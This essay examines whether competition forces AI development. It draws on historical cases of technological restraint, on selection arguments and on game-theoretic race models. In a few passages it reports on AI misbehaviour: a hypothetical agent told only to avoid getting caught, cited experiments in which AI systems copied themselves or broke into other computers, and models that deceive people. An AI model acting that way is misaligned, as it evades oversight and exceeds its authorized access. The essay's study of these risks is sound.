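Solar geoengineering would cool the earth by reflecting some sunlight into space, most likely with fine particles spread high in the atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion, a return of roughly a thousand to one. Yet for decades after it was first proposed in 1974, climate scientists treated the subject as taboo and hardly studied it. That changed in 2006, when a prominent scientist argued for research in a climate journal. Within two years, the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Outdoor experiments remained rare because environmental groups and many scientists opposed them. Harvard researchers planned a balloon flight over Sweden in 2021 but canceled it after objections from groups including the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous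 people. They abandoned the project in 2024.

The opposition is partly circular. Critics object to experiments because nobody has shown that the method is safe, and nobody can show this without experiments. No government has used the method yet, which is unsurprising because the particles would take effect within months or a few years, so a government can wait until warming does more harm. Commercial interest has grown, however. A start-up called Make Sunsets began releasing small balloons of sulfur dioxide in 2022, and another, Stardust, raised $60 million in 2025. People have delayed solar geoengineering, but the incentive to use it increases as the planet warms.

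Britain and France put Concorde, a supersonic airliner, into service in 1976, and the Soviet Union briefly carried passengers on a similar plane. The United States had started its own program for fear of losing the market, but Congress stopped paying for it in 1971 amid complaints about cost, noise and pollution. Two years later American regulators banned civilian supersonic flight over land. Concorde burned so much fuel and had so few permitted routes that only two airlines bought it, and they retired it in 2003.

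People had therefore built supersonic airliners, used them for 27 years and then gone without them for more than two decades. The reasons were mostly economic, so the case is poor evidence that societies can resist a lucrative technology. It is better evidence against the fear of falling behind, because the United States let its rivals win and Boeing still went on to dominate long-distance travel with the slower 747. Supersonic airliners may also return. In 2025 the American company Boom flew a small test plane faster than sound, and the US president ordered regulators to lift the ban on supersonic flight over land.

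Japan's turn away from firearms, which Hanks and Hanks cited as a temporary retreat, is the most famous case of a country giving up a weapon. Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, told the story in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them on a scale that few European armies could match. After the Tokugawa family unified the country, its government brought gunmaking under central control and ordered fewer and fewer guns, and the samurai went back to the sword for more than two centuries. Perrin offered this as proof that people can choose to turn back from a technology.

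Historians of Japan have doubted much of Perrin's case. The Tokugawa government never abolished guns. It kept its own stocks, as did local lords, schools went on teaching gunnery, and farmers used licensed guns against wild boar. After the government crushed a large rebellion in 1638, Japan had no major battles for some two hundred years. That peace is enough to explain why gunsmiths had little work and made few improvements, even if Japan never chose to give up guns. The part of Perrin's case that survives is that the government was strong enough to control production at home and had no armed rival to fear until Western warships arrived in the 1850s.

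### Biological weapons

By 1969 the United States military had approved seven biological agents for use, and plants such as the one at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could make 650 tons of agent a month, according to Christopher Davis (1999) in *Nuclear blindness*. That November President Richard Nixon ended offensive research and ordered existing stocks destroyed. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* recounts that he was under pressure at home and abroad over the use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam. His order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), dropped the phrase "Chemical and Biological Warfare" and renamed the biological side a research program.

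Nixon ended the US biological weapons program unilaterally, before any treaty required it and despite having a hostile rival. The United States gave up less than it seems, because it already had nuclear weapons and had little to gain from perfecting a cheap weapon that poorer states could copy. Still, the program had produced working weapons, and no later administration is known to have revived it.

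The Biological Weapons Convention followed. Countries began signing it on April 10, 1972, and it came into force on March 26, 1975. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but, as *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases* notes, did not allow inspections.

The Soviet Union signed at once, although its leaders thought the agreement worthless and did not believe that the Americans had disarmed. In 1973 and 1974 they set up an organization, later called Biopreparat, to develop biological weapons behind a front of civilian biotechnology. Davis writes that it ran 52 sites and probably employed at least 50,000 people at its height, with about 15,000 more in the Ministry of Defense's own laboratories. Civilian work never made up much more than 15 percent of the activity at any site. According to *The Curious Incident of Crick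 in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, Soviet scientists had begun to use recombinant DNA methods, which splice genes from one organism into another, for weapons even before the Asilomar conference of February 1975. At the conference, Western biologists agreed to limit their own experiments with the same methods.

By 1985 the Soviet Union had plague warheads available for intercontinental missiles. Western governments took the Soviet biological weapons program seriously only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the program in 1992. Iraq also ran a secret program, and by its own account had loaded 25 missile warheads with biological agents by the end of 1990. It didn't fire them in the 1991 Gulf War.

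Suspicion has lasted because nobody has the right to inspect. The Arms Control Association reported in 2005 that the US State Department still accused Russia of keeping an offensive program. In 2025, the department said nobody had ever verified that China had dismantled its old program (The Washington Times, 2025).

Both sides of the debate can use this history. The Soviet Union built weapons that others had renounced, under cover of a treaty it had signed. But the United States and Britain went without these weapons in those years and did not lose the Cold War for lack of them. For biological weapons, then, P2 (the premise that a rival will build the technology whatever we do) was true, but P3 (the premise that falling behind is worse than the danger of hurrying) was false, at least for countries with other means of deterrence.

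### Why the record misleads

Cases of restraint are easy to undercount because of a selection effect. Technologies that people build leave factories, users and museum exhibits, while those they don't build leave a memo at most. Suppose that engineers proposed a hundred dangerous machines, that governments built 60 and dropped 40, and that historians remember all 60 but only four of the others. Going by the remembered cases, governments built 94 percent of the machines, when the true figure is 60 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

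Hindsight makes this worse. Maas's essay describes how people reinterpret a decision not to build something as proof that it would never have worked, and assume that the government would have raced ahead if it had seen a chance. Believers in the prediction can also call any remaining example of restraint a delay, because the technology could still be built later, so between the two arguments they can explain away any counterexample.

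Errors can also make restraint look more common than it is. In 1985 a careful historian would have listed the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, even though the Soviet Union was secretly developing biological weapons. Any current list of renounced weapons may contain similar mistakes. Maas and AI Impacts were also looking for restraint when they compiled their collections, and many of their entries are candidates that no one has studied closely. The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that restraint never happens, but not to estimate how often it does.

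### What makes restraint easier, and where AI stands

Restraint has been easiest when the people holding back had little to lose. Human cloning has hardly any market, and a company that cooled the planet would struggle to charge for it. An AI developer, by contrast, can sell each new model and use the income to train the next one. Maas notes that governments have more readily abandoned projects whose payoff was distant and uncertain and which produced nothing to sell in the meantime. AI looked like such a project when DARPA gave up on thinking machines, but it no longer does.

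It also helps if few parties can build the technology. In this respect, AI is easier to restrain than its commercial value would suggest. Peter Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and that a few suppliers provide the machines and memory those factories need. (He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors halting the development of superintelligence, and is not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.) The United States and China dominate AI development, and still fairly few researchers can meaningfully advance the most capable models.

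The small number of leaders matters because copying a technology is easier than inventing it. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that few countries combine the wealth, skills, capital and rule of law that innovation needs, whereas a country that copies an existing technology already knows that it works and what it is good for. Regulators therefore have a much better chance of preventing a first version than of stopping its spread. An AI model can be copied as files. A leading open model takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

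Visible facilities help as well. Neighbors notice a nuclear power station long before it opens, whereas Biopreparat could pass off weapons laboratories as pharmaceutical plants. AI falls in between. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centers, which are hard to hide. But as AI Impacts observes, an outsider can't easily tell whether a data center is training a new model or updating a search engine. And once a model has been trained, a few chips are enough to run it.

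Training may not remain easy to detect. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, an equally capable one would take about 3,700 of the same chips in three years at the low rate, and less than one at the high rate. The range is so wide that nobody can say how long large data centers will remain a reliable sign of dangerous work. Researchers are also learning to spread training across many small sites, and smugglers move chips out of sight of governments.

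Stigma can hold people back even when the law is weak or the profits are large. A drug company that secretly infected volunteers would lose its standing in medicine, and perhaps its business. Scientific taboos are strongest when a field is young, because few people have staked their careers on it. Mirror biology is still at that stage, but AI passed it long ago. Public attitudes can still turn against a technology that everyone uses. Eisikovits cites American school districts that banned phones after evidence emerged that they harmed teenagers' mental health, though these bans restricted where children could use phones and did not try to stop anyone from making them.

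Restraint may also need to be more complete for AI than for earlier technologies. If one country builds nuclear power stations while others refrain, the danger grows roughly with the number of stations, so the others' restraint still reduces it. But a single AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case even a level of compliance that would be a great success for most treaties would not be enough.

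### Why order and timing matter

None of this refutes Bostrom's conjecture, which may well be true. But he wrote that the outcome may still depend on the order in which technologies arrive, the laws and customs in place when they do, and the choices people make. People also don't have to use a capability just because they have it.

Bostrom had earlier given the name "differential technological development" to a policy that takes advantage of this by slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. Suppose that a dangerous technology would arrive in ten years and the defense against it in fifteen, and that each year without the defense carries a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. The five unprotected years add up to a risk of nearly 10 percent. People could avoid that risk by delaying the dangerous technology five years or finishing the defense five years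 sooner. Either way, both technologies eventually exist, as the conjecture predicts.

Grace suspects that many people overlook this because they treat any nonzero force as unlimited. They assume that if they can't stall AI forever, they can't usefully stall it at all. By contrast, in 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues persuaded American scientists to withhold results on nuclear fission that could have helped Germany. They could not prevent the atomic bomb forever, but they had good reason to care whether Hitler got it before the war ended.

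The policy also has problems. Von Neumann thought that useful and harmful techniques are too closely linked to separate, and Biopreparat supports his view, since it drew on the same biology that produces medicines. Delay can also harm people, such as those who died of strep A while trials of a vaccine were illegal. Grace also reports the objection that researchers can do their best safety work just before a dangerous system arrives, when they know what it will look like. If so, they could achieve little during an early delay, and it would be better to slow down shortly before the system arrives.

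Waiting until late in development to restrict a technology is particularly risky with AI. Developers routinely make many copies of a model during training, and Barnett writes that no one has found a way to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. He adds that nobody knows in advance which abilities a model will have, or how many untracked chips would be too many. A government that waits for a clear warning may get it only after somebody has trained a dangerous model. It could still restrict the model's use, but it would then have to monitor every small cluster able to run it.

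## How could competition turn "can" into "must"?

The competition argument depends on what AI developers could lose by holding back. It doesn't require any law of technology, so someone who thinks Gabor's law is false can still accept it.

### The premises at their strongest

The main reason to believe P1, that several parties can build the technology, is that methods spread. Engineers change jobs, researchers publish, and competitors study each other's products. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich observe that companies often release products that combine ideas from several rivals. They suspect that AI companies will borrow even more freely because some of them publish their models. P1 would be false if one party controlled something the others could not get, such as a secret method or the supply of chips. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks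 (2023) of the Center for AI Safety imagines a laboratory that finds a simple recipe for human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that nobody else has much reason to develop a rival version. He thinks this is highly improbable and expects many AI systems to improve gradually, as they do now.

According to P2, some rival will build the technology whatever we do. Rivals have their own motives, and a party that drops out leaves more customers, engineers and chips for the rest. The weak point is "whatever we do". A rival may be copying our published results, raising money from investors excited by our products, or hurrying because it fears us. Suppose it would need five years alone but only two if it can follow our lead. It will build the technology either way, but holding back would gain us three years, and the argument for hurrying works only if holding back gains no time.

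P3 compares the harm of falling behind with the danger we add by hurrying. Its defenders usually say that second place in AI could be permanent, because recursive self-improvement might turn a small lead into a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to dominate every rival. On the danger of hurrying, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) warns that developers who feel competitive pressure may take less care, making it more likely that people lose control of an AI system. The paper refers to "perceived" pressure, and a company that wrongly believes a rival is close behind will cut the same corners as one that really has such a rival.

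P3 can be true for a company and false for the public. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that hurrying cuts a company's chance of falling behind from 60 percent to 30 percent and raises the chance of a catastrophe from 5 percent to 8 percent. Hurrying removes 30 percentage points of one risk and adds 3 of the other, so it is worthwhile unless the catastrophe would be more than ten times as bad as falling behind. A company that expects either event to bankrupt it may consider them about equally bad, and hurry. For everybody else, a catastrophe that killed millions of people would be far more than ten times as bad as one bankruptcy. P3 would be false even for the company if second place were tolerable or if it could catch up later.

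P4 is the claim that nobody could check and enforce an agreement to hold back in time. The best reasons for it are that developers can copy and hide software, and that the Soviet Union ran an enormous weapons program in violation of a treaty that had no inspections. But inspectors only need to catch cheating early enough for the others to respond. If a cheater needs a year of secret work to gain a lead the others can't close, and inspectors would notice after four months, the others still have eight months to respond. P4 would be false in that case, even though the inspections are far from perfect.

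P4 is also much weaker for companies than for countries. Freese (2026) points out in *Competition Is Not an Excuse* that governments regulate industries because careful companies lose business to careless ones. On this view, when a company says it can't slow down because its competitors won't, it gives a reason for a rule that binds them all. This reply works only where some authority can regulate all the competitors. A US law can bind every American developer, but no authority can impose a rule on both the United States and China.

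The premises also affect each other. If dozens of parties can build the technology, one party's restraint makes little difference and an agreement is hard to police, but if only three can, each one's restraint matters more and they can watch each other. Evidence that few parties can build the technology therefore weakens other premises as well as P1.

### Foresight and selection

Two mechanisms, foresight and selection, could lead from these premises to a world in which everybody builds. Under foresight, each party sees what it would lose by coming second and chooses to build. Under selection, parties that hold back lose money, talent, territory or influence, and those that build come to dominate, regardless of what anyone intended.

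Foresight can create pressure to compete immediately, because the people in charge only have to expect a loss. That expectation can be mistaken, and better information or a believable promise from the rival may be enough to remove the pressure. Game theory studies how such choices affect each other.

Selection doesn't depend on what people expect. Imagine that the heads of ten AI companies all think racing is wrong, and nine of them refuse to race. If the tenth company races and wins most of the customers, most AI will come from that company in a few years, even though its own head disapproved of racing. Persuading people that racing is wrong does little good, since those who act on that belief lose influence. But selection is slower than foresight, because it acts only after losses have happened.

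In practice, fear and selection mix. People fear coming second partly because they have watched other companies fail. Selection can also act inside an organization that survives. For example, a board may replace a cautious chief executive with a bolder one even when the company has lost very little.

### Dafoe's theory

Allan Dafoe, who now works at Google DeepMind, set out his theory of selection among groups in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He began with the term "technological determinism", which had become mostly a label critics used for views they wanted to dismiss. He proposed using it instead for a family of claims that put more weight than usual on technology's tendencies to develop autonomously and to shape society.

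These tendencies come in degrees, and a writer can stress one more than the other. Ellul's concept of self-augmentation is mainly about autonomy, and Winner's version of the technological imperative is about shaping. Hughes's concept of technological momentum involves both.

Dafoe also traced some of the quarrels to the meaning of "technology". If the word covers only machines, the claim that technology shapes society is bold. If it also covers armies, offices and ways of organizing work, the claim is easier to defend but less surprising, because technology then already includes much of society.

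He argued that determinists and their opponents can both be right under different conditions, which he called scope conditions. The most prominent is the scale of analysis. A historian who studies steamboat boilers over a few decades of American politics will find lawmakers and boat owners making choices that could have gone differently, while someone who compares continents over several centuries will notice that nearly every country ended up using engines.

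Dafoe explains the large-scale pattern through military-economic adaptationism. Groups differ in their tools and institutions. Some combinations produce more wealth or military force, and the groups that have them tend to conquer their neighbors, outspend them or frighten them into copying. Over time, the surviving groups grow more alike in whatever gives them power. Competition therefore limits the paths that history can take, even if technology has no will of its own.

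He presented the theory as a special case of a broader one, sociotechnical selectionism, in which arrangements of people and machines spread or die out for any reason, such as military power or the preferences of voters, customers or a profession. Mild versions of the view that societies construct their technologies are also special cases of it. The disagreement is therefore partly a factual one about how far war and trade, rather than other factors, decided which arrangements spread in a given period.

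Farming shows the mechanism at its most powerful. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi describes how farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Early farmers were also more malnourished and had more disease, but no group could have stopped the spread of farming by refusing to farm. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, and almost the whole world ended up with a way of life that most people would probably not have chosen.

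Applied to AI, Dafoe's theory suggests that societies that use a powerful technology well will eventually displace or convert those that don't. But the theory is most convincing over centuries and across many groups, while the executives who say they have no choice are talking about months and three or four rivals.

### Alexander's rats

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander told a fable about selection in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Rats arrive on an island full of food and spend their spare time making art. They multiply until there is barely enough to eat. One sect then gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die in each generation. Eventually no rat makes art, and any sect that tries to revive it goes extinct.

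Alexander thought sweatshops, military spending and the competition for houses near good schools all followed the same pattern. When people compete for one thing and can get more of it by sacrificing something else they value, those who make the sacrifice do well and the others have to follow or fail. In the end everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but they have all lost what they sacrificed. He named this process Moloch, after the god in a poem by Allen Ginsberg.

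His examples don't all work the same way. The rats die if they keep making art. Countries that spend too little on weapons usually survive, so if all countries buy missiles, fear of invasion is a better explanation than that the countries without missiles were wiped out. The distinction matters because people can sometimes reduce fear by negotiating, whereas negotiation would not have solved the rats' food shortage.

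Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a blog reply, objects that Alexander seems to assume people behave completely selfishly, and that niceness can win if they are even 5 percent less selfish. Whether 5 percent is enough depends on what the less selfish people can do. Even a few customers who refuse to buy from a company that cheats can change what is profitable, but a few artists on a starving island can't change anything. The objection is therefore strongest where rivals deal with each other repeatedly and have resources to spare.

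Alexander himself saw that competition is often too weak to produce the result he described. He listed spare resources, physical limits, the need to satisfy customers and workers, and coordination as things that hold the process back. But he expected most of these to fail as technology improved. He hoped for a "Gardener", a power above all competition that would protect human values.

Assadi finds three ways out: a world government could forbid practices that are advantageous but unwanted, rivals could make a strong agreement, or defense could become so much easier than attack that each community could ignore what its neighbors were doing. Someone who gives each of these a 50 percent chance, assuming the ones before it fail, is left with a 12.5 percent chance that none of them happens. If competition is then certain to decide the future, that is the lowest probability this person can consistently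 give to a future that nobody chose. Defensive advantage is the easiest of the three to overlook, since a country that can protect itself from a stronger rival can go slowly without the rival's consent.

### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks moves the argument from the groups that build AI to the AI systems themselves. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems already meet all three, since companies build different models, base new ones on old ones, and drop those that sell badly.

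He then argues that the systems which spread fastest will tend to be selfish, meaning that they spread at other people's expense, intentionally or not. His clearest example compares an AI agent that never breaks the law with one instructed only to avoid getting caught. The second has all the options of the first and a few more, so it will sometimes earn its owner more. A company that refuses to use such agents falls behind one that uses them. People also hand over more decisions as the agents prove reliable, because checking the work takes time.

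Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that this has begun. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that engineers could inspect. Later systems learned for themselves, and their developers understand them less well. This change is weak evidence that competition forced developers to abandon a safer way of doing the same work. Deep Blue could only play chess, and developers gave up transparency partly because nobody knew how to build a transparent system that could do what the newer ones do.

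Boudry and Friederich make the more basic objection that selection need not favor selfish machines when people control it. Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet most breeds are friendlier than wolves because people decide which dogs reproduce. Boudry and Friederich call AI "domesticated" in the same sense, since developers decide which models to release, copy or discard. Selection by people with some foresight produces what those people want, which can still be dangerous, as with fighting dogs and autonomous weapons.

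They also give examples in which competition made technology safer. Airlines want passengers to trust them, and regulators punish those that cut corners. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, the security failures that came to light led to expensive settlements, which contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Selection eliminated the company partly because it had been careless. The two philosophers acknowledge that the comparison with AI has limits. Engineers know how a reactor or an airplane is likely to fail, whereas AI has many more uses and its developers often can't explain what a model does.

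In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argue that even careful breeders can judge a complex AI system only by its behavior, and may miss a failure that is rare but catastrophic. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or broke into other computers to do so. They grant that this ability did not come from evolution, but they say it could allow uncontrolled evolution to start.

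In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision would be dangerous, and he would probably ban them. But he denies that today's market resembles this. Thousands of human users with different tastes still do the selecting, much as thousands of farmers once bred different kinds of crops without a central plan. When a model deceives people, developers retrain it, so deception has so far been a disadvantage.

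If he is right about the present, customers, regulators and developers still set the terms on which AI systems compete, and could change them. Hendrycks also allows for this, writing that "unprecedented global and economic coordination" could prevent the competitive struggle and thwart natural selection. He warns about what happens if people don't coordinate, but he doesn't separately prove that they can't.

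### What selection needs

For selection to leave only the parties that build, competitive pressure has to be strong, last long enough, and eliminate the losers. The stronger the pressure, the less time it needs. Suppose companies that race grow by 30 percent a year, cautious ones grow by 20 percent, and each group starts with half the market. The racers need about 27 years to reach 90 percent of the market. If the racers grow by 100 percent a year instead, they need a little over four years.

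The slower case also shows that companies can lose market share without disappearing. After 27 years of growing at 20 percent a year, the cautious companies hold only a tenth of the market, but they are more than a hundred times their original size and could stay in business. They may not have any influence left, however, and a company that wants to set standards for the whole industry may care more about its share than its size.

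For selection to work, the rules of competition also have to stay the same for long enough. Assadi points out that when technology changes quickly, a practice may stop being an advantage before everyone has adopted it. He accepts that choice and imitation seem to explain more of the modern world than the elimination of losers does, but warns that selection could become important again if technology ever stops changing. Rapid progress in AI therefore makes it harder for selection to act on companies and countries. It may make selection among AI systems easier, since Hendrycks expects their generations to become extremely short.

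Large cash reserves weaken selection among companies. If holding back costs a company $5 billion a year and it has $50 billion to spare, it can cover that loss for ten years. A start-up that has to raise money again in nine months doesn't have this freedom. But even at a company with large reserves, shareholders may remove the chief executive long before the money runs out, and researchers may leave for a competitor, so the company could survive but abandon its policy of restraint.

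Great powers face even less danger of elimination. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz observed in 1979 that few states die, while many firms do. Britain and France lost their empires and fell behind the United States and the Soviet Union, yet both still exist and govern themselves. Nuclear weapons make conquest of a great power even less likely. A country under competitive pressure can still lose territory or allies, and its government can fall. Japan survived the arrival of Western warships in the 1850s, but the Tokugawa government collapsed in 1868, and its successors set out to build a modern army and industry.

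In the near term, then, competition works mostly through foresight. Leaders of rich companies and powerful states hurry mainly because they expect to lose something if they don't, and they could be wrong.

### Pressure and necessity

The competition argument easily shows that rivals put pressure on each other, since a party is under pressure if it would lose anything it values by holding back. But competition makes development necessary only if the party would lose so much by holding back that it could no longer achieve the aim behind the "must", such as staying solvent or independent.

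The difference between "can" and "must" depends on how much a party would lose by holding back for a given time. Suppose a company loses 2 percent of its original customers for every month it delays a new model, and would go bankrupt if it lost half of them. It would lose 12 percent in a six-month delay, which would be painful but survivable, and would go bankrupt after 25 months. The statement "we cannot slow down" is then false for a delay of six months and true for one of three years, so it is incomplete unless it specifies a period.

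The loss should also exclude whatever the party can win back. If half of the lost customers would return once the new model came out, the long-run loss from the six-month delay is 6 percent. The answer also depends on the company's aim. It could survive a two-year delay, but it may not be able to wait even two weeks if it wants to always have the best model on the market.

The best reply for someone who defends the "must" is that losses from delay may not grow steadily. With recursive self-improvement, a party might lose almost nothing in the first six months of a delay and then find that it can never catch up with its rival. If nobody knew when that point would come, even a short delay would be dangerous. But this reply depends on how quickly a lead would grow, whether the party behind could copy or steal what it lacked, and whether the leader could use its advantage before others responded.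 If the lead grows slowly or is lost to copying or theft, the party that delays loses some customers or prestige, and it can choose to accept that.

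## What do formal models of a race show?

If competition works mostly through foresight, the argument that it forces AI development depends on what each party expects its rivals to do. Game theorists give each outcome a payoff, a number for how much a party values it, and work out which choice has the highest payoff. The payoffs in the following example are invented, but changing them one at a time shows which beliefs the conclusion "we must race" depends on.

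### Two developers

Suppose two developers each decide whether to race to build a powerful AI system or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. If both hold back, each gets 70. If only one races and there is no disaster, the racer gets 100 and the other gets 10. If both race and there is no disaster, each is equally likely to win, so each gets 55 on average. A disaster gives everyone −100. It happens with probability q if either developer races, and never if both hold back.

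A developer that races alone gets 100 with probability 1 − q and −100 with probability q. Its expected payoff is therefore 100(1 − q) − 100q, or 100 − 200q. The other payoffs follow in the same way:

| Developer | Rival | Developer's expected payoff | q = 0.1 | q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Holds back | 100 − 200q | 80 | 60 |
| Holds back | Holds back | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Races | Races | 55 − 155q | 39.5 | 24 |
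| Holds back | Races | 10 − 110q | −1 | −12 |

When q is 0.1, each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing yields 80 instead of 70 if the rival holds back, and 39.5 instead of −1 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 39.5 each, although they would get 70 each if both held back. This situation is called a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back would not be enough, because each developer would gain by breaking it.

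When q is 0.2, racing alone brings only 60, so a developer that expects its rival to hold back should do the same. If it expects the rival to race, it should still race, because 24 is better than −12. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which the only reason to race is fear that the other party will. It has two stable outcomes, one where both race and one where neither does.

The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game when the probability of disaster, q, is high enough that racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint. The two are worth the same when 100 − 200q = 70, which gives q = 0.15. Compared with mutual restraint, a sole racer gains 30 if all goes well and loses 170 in a disaster, so the threshold is 30 / (30 + 170). The worse a disaster is relative to the prize, the lower this threshold is.

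A philosophy teacher's post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses a similar model in which a mutual pause is worth zero. In that model, the race switches from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game at a 10 percent risk of doom if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The author points out that the payoff for losing doesn't affect this threshold, so fear of losing can't turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

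That is correct, but fear of losing also affects how much the developers must trust each other. Suppose one of them thinks its rival will hold back with probability c. At q = 0.2, holding back is worth 70c − 12(1 − c), while racing is worth 60c + 24(1 − c). Holding back is the better choice only if c is above about 78 percent, so a developer that is 75 percent sure of its rival should race. If losing were worth 60 instead of 10, equal racers would get 80 on average before counting disasters, and the threshold would fall to 62 percent. In an assurance game, an agreement can work without penalties, but each developer may need strong evidence about the other before acting on it.

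In another version, neither developer has a reason to want an agreement. If mutual restraint were worth 50 instead of 70, both would prefer racing together to holding back together whenever q was below about 3 percent. Game theorists call this deadlock. Someone who thinks that AI is fairly safe and that delay has large downsides may see the race this way.

### When a second racer adds danger

So far, a disaster has been equally likely with one racer or two. If the rival is certain to race, the developer therefore faces the same expected loss from disaster, −100q, whether or not it races. The remaining payoff is 55(1 − q) for racing and 10(1 − q) for not racing, so racing is better at any q below 1, even if a disaster is worth minus a million. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies this reasoning to AGI and argues against the common intuition that a large enough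 catastrophe must eventually deter people from deploying it too early.

Developers may race even when they expect to lose from racing. At q = 0.4, a developer whose rival races has an expected payoff of −7 from racing and −34 from holding back. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn found the same pattern in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), which models firms dividing scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, once the market passes a critical size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms also shifts resources from safety to speed.

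The cancellation assumes that the rival will race whatever the developer does (P2) and that the developer adds no danger by joining in. The second assumption is doubtful for AI, because another racer adds another system that could go wrong and may push the leader to take less care.

Let p be the probability of disaster with one racer and r the probability with two. Against a rival that races, the developer now gets 55 − 155r if it races and 10 − 110p if it holds back. Racing is better when

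45(1 − r) > 110(r − p).

The left side of the inequality is what the developer gains by not falling behind, counted only if there is no disaster. The right side is the danger it adds by hurrying, r − p, multiplied by the 110-point difference between losing and a disaster. The inequality is therefore a numerical version of P3, the claim that falling behind is worse than the added danger.

If one racer creates a 10 percent risk, holding back is worth −1. Racing is worth 55 − 155r, where r is the risk when both race. Holding back is therefore better only if r is above 56/155, or about 36 percent, which is more than triple the risk from one racer. These payoffs support P3 unless racing is extremely dangerous.

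They do so largely because losing is so bad. If losing is worth 60 instead, equal racers get 80 on average when nothing goes wrong, and racing is worth 80 − 180r. Holding back is worth 60 × 0.9 − 100 × 0.1, or 44, which is better once r is above 20 percent. That is only double the 10 percent risk with one racer. Two people who agree about every danger of AI could therefore disagree about P3 because one expects the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage and the other expects the loser to stay rich and safe.

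Above these thresholds, the game can become chicken. If one racer creates a 10 percent risk and two create a 40 percent risk, each developer wants to race only if the other does not. A developer then gains by convincing its rival that it will never back down. If one racer creates a 20 percent risk and two create more than about 43 percent, each developer does best by holding back, whatever its rival does.

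Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue for changing the payoffs in a similar way. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2, and holding back alone 0. They lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of dangers such as nuclear instability and loss of control. They also lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, because a winner may not be able to dominate anyone if rivals are close behind or can steal its models. They intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes.

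With these payoffs, a developer does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, but does better by racing if its rival races. The table alone is therefore a weak case for restraint. Their stronger argument is that a developer can influence its rival's choice. One side's racing can convince the other that it has to race too, and a side that holds back can still use deterrence and offers of cooperation. If they are right, a table that treats the rival's choice as independent leaves out one of the main drawbacks of racing.

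### What a penalty can do

Regulators can change the game by changing the payoffs. In the original example at q = 0.1, a fine of just over 10 for racing makes racing alone worth less than mutual restraint. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each developer still has to believe that the other will hold back. Against a developer that races, racing yields 39.5 and holding back yields −1, so a fine above 40.5 makes holding back the better choice whatever the other developer does.

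A fine can also do harm. In a deadlock, it would stop a race that both developers had good reason to want. Han and colleagues studied rewards and punishments in a model of technology races where the winners gain far more than everyone else. They found that punishment can slow developers who ignore safety, but under other conditions it holds back useful innovation. A regulator therefore needs to estimate the risk before it can know whether a penalty will help.

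### *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of an AI race. In the model, each team tries to build the first powerful AI and chooses only how careful to be.

Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, differences in capability affect who wins more than differences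 in safety do.

Armstrong and his coauthors then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, so all teams choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. If a team lowers s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth se. But the team is also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

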